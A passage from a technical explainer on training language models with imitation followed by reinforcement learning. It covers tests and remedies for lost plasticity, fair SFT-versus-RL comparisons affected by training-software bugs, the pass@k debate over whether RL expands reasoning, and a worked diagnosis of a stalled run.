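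The network may also fit the training trajectories but do worse than the control on held-out tasks, as in the warm-start problem. If the refit works but RL still makes no progress, the cause may be the critic, the KL penalty or the reward.

The loss at the end of the refit is a fairer measure than the loss at the beginning, which overconfidence alone can make high. Suppose the control's held-out loss ends at 0.50. If the network that started from imitation has a much higher loss at first but reaches 0.48 in the same number of updates, it can still learn. If its loss stops at 0.70 with every learning rate, it probably can't learn this material as well as the control.

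Two experiments described earlier come close to this test, and both are evidence against lost plasticity. In Razin and colleagues' classification tasks, supervised training quickly succeeded where RL had stalled. In Mei and Osband's digit experiment, long training on a wrong answer hurt ordinary policy gradients but not their new method. That method weights rewards differently, which shouldn't have helped so much if the networks had lost the ability to learn.

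Neither the main experiments by Liu and colleagues nor the published robot results include a supervised refit. For the robot, one could train both the SFT adapter and a new adapter on successful trajectories from the run with the KL penalty, then test them on the unfamiliar actions.

Nikishin and colleagues' buffer experiment suggests a useful check in the other direction, which is to train the control start on the stuck policy's successful rollouts. If the control learns more from them than the stuck policy does, the data contain something the stuck network isn't using.

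### Restoring the ability to learn

Resetting part of a network works best when the learner keeps enough data to relearn what the reset destroys. Nikishin and colleagues found that emptying the replay buffer during training was highly harmful. PPO has no such buffer, and Juliani and Ash found that resetting only the final layer failed under all three kinds of change they tested. A learner that started from imitation can relearn from its demonstrations, and the old policy can also serve as a teacher for the new weights, as in the robot experiment with the KL penalty.

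A gentler kind of reset, *shrink and perturb*, multiplies all the weights by a number below 1 and adds a little random noise. *When Does Re-initialization Work?* (2022) keeps 40% of each old weight and adds 10% of a newly initialized one. In simple networks, shrinking the weights preserves the most likely answer but makes the network less confident, so it can help exploration as well as plasticity. Ash and Adams found that the method did better on a growing dataset than retraining from scratch each time. Earlier training can therefore be worth keeping even if an ordinary warm start does worse than starting from scratch.

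Penalizing large weights has had mixed results. It substantially reduced the loss of plasticity in Dohare and colleagues' long sequences of tasks. It helped somewhat in Ash and Adams's experiments, but fresh networks trained with the same penalty still did better. Juliani and Ash had success with a penalty that pulls the weights toward their initial values. For a network that starts from imitation, the natural equivalent would be to pull the weights toward those of the base model.

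In language models, the strength of this regularization during pretraining also matters. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) varied *weight decay*, which shrinks the weights slightly at every update. For a 1-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model with long pretraining, the usual setting of 0.1 gave the lowest pretraining loss, but 0.3 gave better results after fine-tuning on reasoning tasks. They tested supervised fine-tuning, not RL. The finding is mainly useful to people who train their own base models.

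Raising the learning rate can compensate for larger weights and help a network overwrite old features. Ash and Adams found settings at which warm-started networks matched fresh ones, but training then took about as long as starting over, apparently because the networks forgot what they had learned first. In the 2025 experiments, Lyle and colleagues closed the gap between warm-started and fresh networks on CIFAR-10 by raising the learning rate again when the data changed and keeping the weights from growing. On Atari games, repeated increases sometimes helped and sometimes made training unstable. Raising the rate several times early on and then keeping it low worked better. After an imitation start, a high rate could also erase the skills learned from imitation, so short trials should measure those skills as well as the reward.

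If a language model fails the refit test, the remedy that takes the least computation is usually to go back to an earlier SFT checkpoint. If none exists, averaging the model's weights with those of the base model takes almost no computation. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, weighting the two models equally gave the best overall score after RL, while giving the SFT model more weight favored mathematics over other subjects. The repaired model may score much lower at first, as theirs did, so it makes sense to repeat the refit test and a short RL run before rejecting it.

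## Diagnosing a run: which measurements separate help from harm

A supervised refit can show whether a network has lost plasticity, but a disappointing run has many other possible causes. A useful first check is whether the imitation start did worse than a control start would have. This requires a fair comparison, and several published comparisons turned out to be unfair to one side.

### Setting up a fair comparison

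The two runs need equal total computation, including the SFT stage. Limozin, Durech and colleagues (2026), in *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning*, count about 6 arithmetic operations per model parameter for each token of SFT and 8 for each token of RL, because RL also requires generating the text. By that count, their SFT stage, three passes over 46,000 solutions, took as much computation as about 100 of their RL steps. A control run without SFT should therefore get about 100 extra RL steps, or about 200 if its answers are half as long.

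If the control runs past that point, the same two runs can be compared after equal numbers of RL steps to measure the effect of the starting policy, and after equal total computation to see whether SFT was worth the computation it used.

Each starting point also needs its own settings. A learning rate that suits a base model can erase what a clone has learned, and the lower rate that suits the clone can barely change the base model. Both should get the same number of tuning trials, scored on tasks not used in the final comparison.

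Each start needs several runs because final scores vary between seeds. If the standard deviation across seeds is 2 points, the difference between two averages of three seeds has a standard error of $2\sqrt{2/3}$, or about 1.6 points. A gap of 3 points would then be weak evidence, and a gap of 7 would be strong. Training should also continue until both curves are flat, in case they cross late.

The limit on answer length can bias the result too. A rambling answer may hit the limit before it states a result, and the checker then marks it wrong. Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real*, compared a 1.5-billion-parameter model before and after RL on the same 1,000 problems. With a limit of about 8,000 tokens, the model hit the limit on 31% of attempts before RL and 12% after it, which made RL look better than it was. With a limit of about 32,000 tokens, those shares fell to 6% and 0.4%,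 and RL's advantage in pass@1 shrank from 19 points to 8.

### How software bugs made SFT look weak

Limozin and colleagues found that errors in widely used training software had weakened the SFT baselines in several papers. Those papers proposed *mixed-policy* methods, which combine demonstrations and RL in one stage, and reported that these methods beat SFT followed by RL.

The more serious bug was in DeepSpeed, a library for training large models. To save memory, training software often splits a batch into parts, adds up their gradients and updates the weights once. From September 2024, one memory-saving mode of DeepSpeed passed only the first part's gradient to the optimizer. With eight parts, seven-eighths of the demonstrations in a batch had no effect. The other bug made OpenRLHF and some other frameworks average the loss within each part and then average those averages. If one part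 contained 100 tokens and another 900, each token in the shorter part counted nine times as much as a token in the longer one.

Fixing both bugs raised the average SFT score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 48.3 to 54.0, and the DeepSpeed fix alone brought it to 53.4. SRFT, one of the mixed-policy methods, had a weak baseline because of its SFT settings instead, which included a learning rate ten times lower. Limozin and colleagues got 48.3 with those settings and 53.8 with better ones.

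The next table shows average scores on mathematics benchmarks. Limozin and colleagues reran LUFFY and ReLIFT once each and took the other mixed-policy scores from the original papers.

| Method | How it uses demonstrations | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| LUFFY | Adds an expert's solution to each group of rollouts | 46.3 | 14.4 |
| ReLIFT | Alternates RL with SFT on problems the model fails | 48.8 | 15.6 |
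| SRFT | Combines the SFT and RL losses in every batch | 53.2 | 16.2 |
| Prefix-RFT | Has the model continue the opening of an expert's solution | 51.8 | 17.0 |
| HPT | Uses SFT when every rollout fails and GRPO otherwise | 52.7 | 21.5 |
| SFT alone, corrected | Copies them in a separate stage | 52.2 | 33.9 |
| SFT, then RL, corrected | Copies them in a separate stage before RL | 57.0 | 43.7 |

SFT followed by RL beat the best mixed-policy method by 3.8 points on Qwen and 22.2 on Llama. The full Qwen run took about twice as much computation as LUFFY by the same counting rule. But a shortened version, with 50 RL steps instead of 500 and a higher learning rate, took a little over half as much as LUFFY and still scored 55.6.

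Coverage probably explains the large gap on Llama. Llama's pretraining included little mathematical reasoning, so at first its own attempts nearly always failed. After SFT, it began RL with a training reward of about 60%. With LUFFY and ReLIFT, the reward began near zero and never passed 30%, even though both methods used the same demonstrations.

The experiment is much weaker evidence about traps, because it had no control that ran the same RL from the base model without demonstrations. We therefore don't know whether such a run would eventually have overtaken the others. RL improved the SFT models by 4.8 points on Qwen and 9.8 on Llama, so they weren't completely stuck, but they could still have plateaued at a lower score than the control would have reached. Limozin and colleagues also accept that the mixed-policy methods might catch up with enough steps.

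A bug like DeepSpeed's can easily be mistaken for harm from imitation itself. RL from the faulty SFT checkpoint started and finished with a lower reward than RL from the corrected one. If SFT seems harmful, it makes sense to repeat a short stretch of it in a second framework and check that the losses and gradient sizes nearly match. With the DeepSpeed bug, the reported gradients were much too small.

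### Did RL find anything new?

Measuring pass@k before and after RL helps show what kind of progress a run made. *Sharpening* makes a policy more reliable at tasks it could already solve occasionally, while *discovery* lets it solve tasks it practically never solved before. A task with a 1% success rate already has a 92% chance of at least one success in 256 attempts (pass@256), so sharpening raises pass@1 but can add little to pass@256, whereas discovery raises both. Training can also lower pass@256 by making rare successes rarer. If the success rate falls from 1% to 0.01%, pass@256 falls from 92% to 2.5%.

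*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) started a long dispute by arguing that current RL only sharpens what the base model can already do. It compared base models with versions trained by RL without SFT on mathematics. The RL versions did better with one attempt, but the base models did better with tens or hundreds of attempts. On one benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. In a separate run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell.

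A model can guess a right answer by luck, so Yue and colleagues also read the reasoning behind the base model's rare successes. They found at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 very hard grade-school problems. They also tested a model fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's solutions, and it scored well above its base model at every k on the pass@k curve. In these experiments, imitation expanded the range of problems a model could solve, while RL reduced it. A fall in pass@256 during RL therefore isn't enough to show that an imitation start caused the harm, because the same fall occurs with control starts.

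Researchers on NVIDIA's ProRL project replied in 2025 that earlier runs had stopped too soon for new abilities to develop. They took a 1.5-billion-parameter model already trained on R1's solutions and, according to *Scaling Up RL*, trained it for about 16,000 more GPU-hours in eight successive runs.

Results in *The Invisible Leash* (2025) show both kinds of gain from ProRL on graph-coloring puzzles, where neighboring points need different colors. On the ordinary version, the starting model solved 14% of puzzles in one attempt and all of them within 64. ProRL solved all of them in one attempt, which is sharpening. On a harder version, the starting model's one-attempt score was 0.0% and ProRL's was 88.1%. The starting model's score was reported as 0.000, so its average success rate was below 0.05%, and even 256 attempts would have solved at most 12% of these puzzles. This looks like discovery,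 but formatting may explain part of the gain, since *Scaling Up RL* found that the starting model lost points even on simple algebra because it put its answers in the wrong format.

Yao, Yu and colleagues (2025) tried to reconcile the two sides in *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary*. (RLVR is RL with verifiable rewards, where a program checks each answer.) They argue that RL first reinforces common good actions and only later a rare, better one, as in the earlier three-action example. A run that stops during the first stage will show only the loss of variety.

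In 2026, Yang showed that many published crossovers were inconclusive. All the points on a pass@k curve come from the same set of attempts, so separate error bars at each $k$ can't establish that two curves cross. Yang required an RL model to be reliably ahead at one value of $k$ and reliably behind at a larger one. Of nine public models tested with the usual length limits, only one met this standard, and it no longer did after correcting for the number of tests.

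A cleaner test used a limit of about 32,000 tokens and 1,060 competition problems that weren't in the main training sets. The table shows by how many percentage points RL changed each model's score.

| Model after RL | Change in pass@1 | Change in pass@128 | Reliable crossover? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | +7.6 | −2.0 | Yes |
| ProRL-1.5B | +11.4 | −2.1 | Yes |
| AceReason-7B | +5.3 | +0.8 | No |
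| Skywork-OR1-7B | +3.7 | −0.1 | No |

All four models began RL after SFT on R1's solutions, so these results apply to RL that starts from imitation. ProRL lost some coverage on competition problems despite its long training, although it may have found new solutions to puzzles.

The losses came from a small share of problems. ProRL's starting model had solved two AIME problems in 14 of 128 attempts each. After RL, it solved one 105 times and never solved the other. Yang traced the overall loss to about 2–3% of the problems the starting models could solve. On these, the model kept giving the same wrong answer after RL. Other problems that had been just as hard became several times easier. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) also attributes the loss to problems the starting policy rarely solves, because training can settle on a wrong approach before the model samples a right one.

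An average can also hide newly solvable problems. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tracked problems that a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model had failed in all 256 attempts. Some became solvable during RL, but more problems went from solvable to unsolvable. Most of the useful progress came early. Between epochs 5 and 20, average pass@1 on two benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. When training used only problems with no success among eight rollouts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on hard benchmarks.

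A trained model's pass@k may also understate what it learned. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) had a base model write answers but substituted the RL model's top token wherever the two models' top choices differed, which was at about 4% of positions. With 256 attempts per problem, this combination solved 67.5% of AIME problems, compared with 61.4% for the RL model and 61.6% for the base model. Only the lead over the RL model exceeded the margin of error. The RL model had evidently learned useful choices that didn't depend on its loss of variety.

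Current evidence supports neither the claim that RL only sharpens what a model can already do nor the claim that enough RL always expands what it can solve. To judge a particular run, one should count the problems the model became able to solve separately from those it can no longer solve. For the same total number of attempts, testing more problems is better than making more attempts at each. For one pair of models, Yang estimated that 4,000 problems with 128 attempts each would detect a real loss 88% of the time, compared with 49% for 1,000 problems with 512 attempts each. When a problem appears newly solvable, one should also retry it with the starting policy, since many failures in a row can be bad luck.

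### Matching the signs to a cause

The following table covers the mechanisms from earlier sections, including the one by which imitation helps.

| Mechanism | Expected learning curve | Telltale measurement | What should rescue the run | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage from demonstrations | The imitation start climbs while the control stays near zero | Share of tasks with any success before RL | A few injected solutions for the control | The control finds reward just as often before RL |
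| Too little practice in important situations | Progress stops at one stage, or late skills fade | Success in test rollouts that begin at that stage | Restarts from good situations | The policy already does well from there |
| Bad critic | Reward drops as soon as RL begins | Error in the critic's predictions | Training the critic before the policy | The drop remains with an accurate critic |
| Too much imitation | A high start and an early plateau | Pass@64 and tied failures, compared with an earlier checkpoint | An earlier checkpoint, or a higher sampling temperature | The earlier checkpoint finishes no higher |
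| Better behavior too rare | A long plateau, perhaps with a late rise | Probability of known better solutions | A few injected better solutions | The policy already samples them often |
| KL penalty too strong | Reward flattens as the penalty grows | Size of the penalty relative to the reward at stake | Removing the penalty or resetting its reference | Removing it changes nothing |
| Convention | Good scores with copies, poor scores with other partners | Scores with each kind of partner | Training with the partners it will meet | Scores are the same with every partner |
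| Copied errors | Training reward rises but held-out scores lag | Wrong answers identical to the demonstrator's | Corrected demonstrations, or a reward that penalizes the error | The control makes the same errors as often |
| Lost plasticity | Slow progress even with good data | Loss after a supervised refit | An earlier checkpoint, or averaging with the base model's weights | The refit works as well as it does for the control |

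Two causes can operate together, and a rescue can work for a reason other than the one it was meant to test. For example, injected solutions supply better behavior but also add SFT. Injecting the same number of ordinary demonstrations into another copy of the policy helps check whether the extra SFT explains the improvement.

A few teacher solutions may be enough to raise pass@256. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) trained models in three rounds. In each round, they looked for problems at the edge of what the model could solve, fine-tuned it on a teacher's solutions to about 20 of them, and then ran GRPO. Across five models, this raised average pass@256 by 9.8 points over the starting models, while ordinary RL lowered it by 0.5. The method also changed which problems the models practiced in RL, so the teacher's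 solutions may not account for the whole gain.

The effect of removing a KL penalty is harder to predict. Yue and colleagues found that training with a small penalty gave about the same pass@1 as training without one, but a much lower pass@128. *Scaling Up RL*, however, found that a very small penalty kept training stable and helped prevent entropy collapse. It suggests that the penalty is more useful for a model that has already been through SFT than for a base model. It is therefore safer to remove the penalty from a copy of the run and keep the original going.

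### Signs with more than one meaning

Low entropy can accompany either success or collapse. In one experiment in *Scaling Up RL*, a change to the clipping rule raised entropy without improving learning. Yue and colleagues raised the temperature of an RL-trained model until its entropy matched the base model's, but its pass@k improved only slightly and stayed below the base model's. Low entropy is more worrying if the number of tasks the policy never solves is also growing.

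A higher sampling temperature during training can help even if entropy keeps falling. In *Scaling Up RL*, training at a temperature of 1.2 gave lower rewards at first than training at 0.6 but higher rewards later, even though it only delayed the fall in entropy. Someone judging the change by early rewards or by entropy alone would have rejected it.

Longer answers can mean that a model is reasoning more carefully or that it is failing to stop. When Limozin and colleagues ran RL on a Qwen model after SFT, the model improved while its answers shrank from about 5,000 tokens to 3,700. In one of the ProRL team's runs, answers suddenly became longer because the model was repeating itself.

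An early lead may also reflect style more than ability. Zhang and colleagues forced a base model to begin every answer with "Alright", as its RL-trained version did, and that change alone recovered 35% of the gain from RL. If an imitation start leads by a wide margin early on, prompting the control to use the same format and opening can help check for this.

### A worked diagnosis

The numbers in this example are invented. A team fine-tunes a language model on worked solutions to word problems, then runs 1,000 steps of GRPO with 128 problems per step and eight rollouts per problem. The team also runs the same RL from the base model. The scores are averages over three seeds on held-out problems.

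| Measurement | Imitation start | Control start |
|---|---|---|
| Score at step 100 | 55% | 30% |
| Score at step 1,000 | 61% | 68% |
| Groups with identical rewards at step 1,000 | 80% | 48% |

Imitation seems to have helped by 25 points at step 100, but the run that started from it trails by 7 at step 1,000. The team works through the possible causes, starting with the tests that need the fewest resources.

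Checking the existing logs requires no new runs. Scores differ by only about a point between seeds, and fewer than 2% of answers hit the length limit. SFT took as much computation as 100 RL steps, but giving the control those extra steps wouldn't make the imitation start look better by comparison. GRPO has no critic, so critic error can't explain the result. The KL penalty subtracts only 0.005 per answer on average, while a correct answer adds 1, so the penalty probably isn't limiting the policy.

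The logs also record whether the attempts in a tied group all succeeded or all failed. With the imitation start, every attempt succeeded in 56% of groups and every attempt failed in 24%, compared with 36% and 12% for the control. The imitation start gets no learning signal on about a quarter of the problems because every attempt fails. The team therefore could not fix the ties just by switching to harder problems, as it could have if nearly all of them had been successes.

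Next, the team compares each run's wrong answers on the held-out problems with the demonstrator's. Both runs give the same wrong answer as the demonstrator on about 2% of problems, so copied errors don't explain the gap.

The team then samples 64 attempts at each of 400 random training problems from four policies. Generating text without training on it takes about a quarter of the computation of RL, so this sampling uses about as much computation as 25 RL steps.

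| Policy | Pass@1 | Pass@64 |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation start, before RL | 48% | 82% |
| Imitation start, step 1,000 | 66% | 79% |
| Control start, before RL | 12% | 85% |
| Control start, step 1,000 | 70% | 92% |

RL made the policy that started from imitation more reliable but didn't widen the range of problems it could solve. The control improved in both reliability and range. Raising the sampling temperature from 1 to 1.2 lifts the stuck policy's pass@64 only from 79% to 80%, so a little more randomness is unlikely to widen its range much.

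The samples suggest why. The stuck policy failed all 64 attempts on each of 84 problems. The control solved 58 of those problems, mostly by setting up an equation, whereas the demonstrations had tried possible answers one by one. The team measured the probability of opening with "Let x be" on these problems, which takes almost no computation. It was 3% for the base model, 0.1% after SFT, 0.02% for the stuck policy and 45% for the trained control.

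If 3% of attempts open this way, 22% of groups of eight contain at least one. If only 0.02% do, about one group in 600 contains one. SFT made the better method rare, and RL then made it rarer. Longer training might eventually recover it, but its probability is falling.

Fine-tuning the stuck policy on the control's solutions with supervised learning tests whether the network is damaged. After the same number of updates, the stuck policy reaches a held-out loss of 0.41 and the base model reaches 0.40, so the network can still learn the better method.

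Finally, the team makes copies of the stuck policy, changes one thing in each, and trains them for 200 more RL steps. It repeats each test with three seeds.

| Change | Score after 200 more steps |
|---|---|
| None | 61% |
| Sampling temperature of 1.2 | 62% |
| No KL penalty | 61% |
| SFT on 200 more of the original demonstrations | 61% |
| Rollouts that begin after the first line of an equation-based solution | 67% |
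| SFT on 200 equation-based solutions from the control run | 70% |

Extra SFT on the original demonstrations didn't help, so the added training alone can't explain the improvement from the equation-based ones. The restarts also worked, which confirms that the policy can finish the better method once it has begun. The team concludes that the original demonstrations trapped the policy by making the better method too rare to find.

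The control reaches 69% with the same 200 extra steps, which is too close to 70% to tell which run is better. The team keeps the control run for the current model because it needs no repair. For the next model, the team adds equation-based solutions to the demonstrations, starts RL from an earlier SFT checkpoint, and runs another full comparison with a control. If the team had already had the demonstrations and could have run only 100 RL steps, the original imitation start would have been the better choice.
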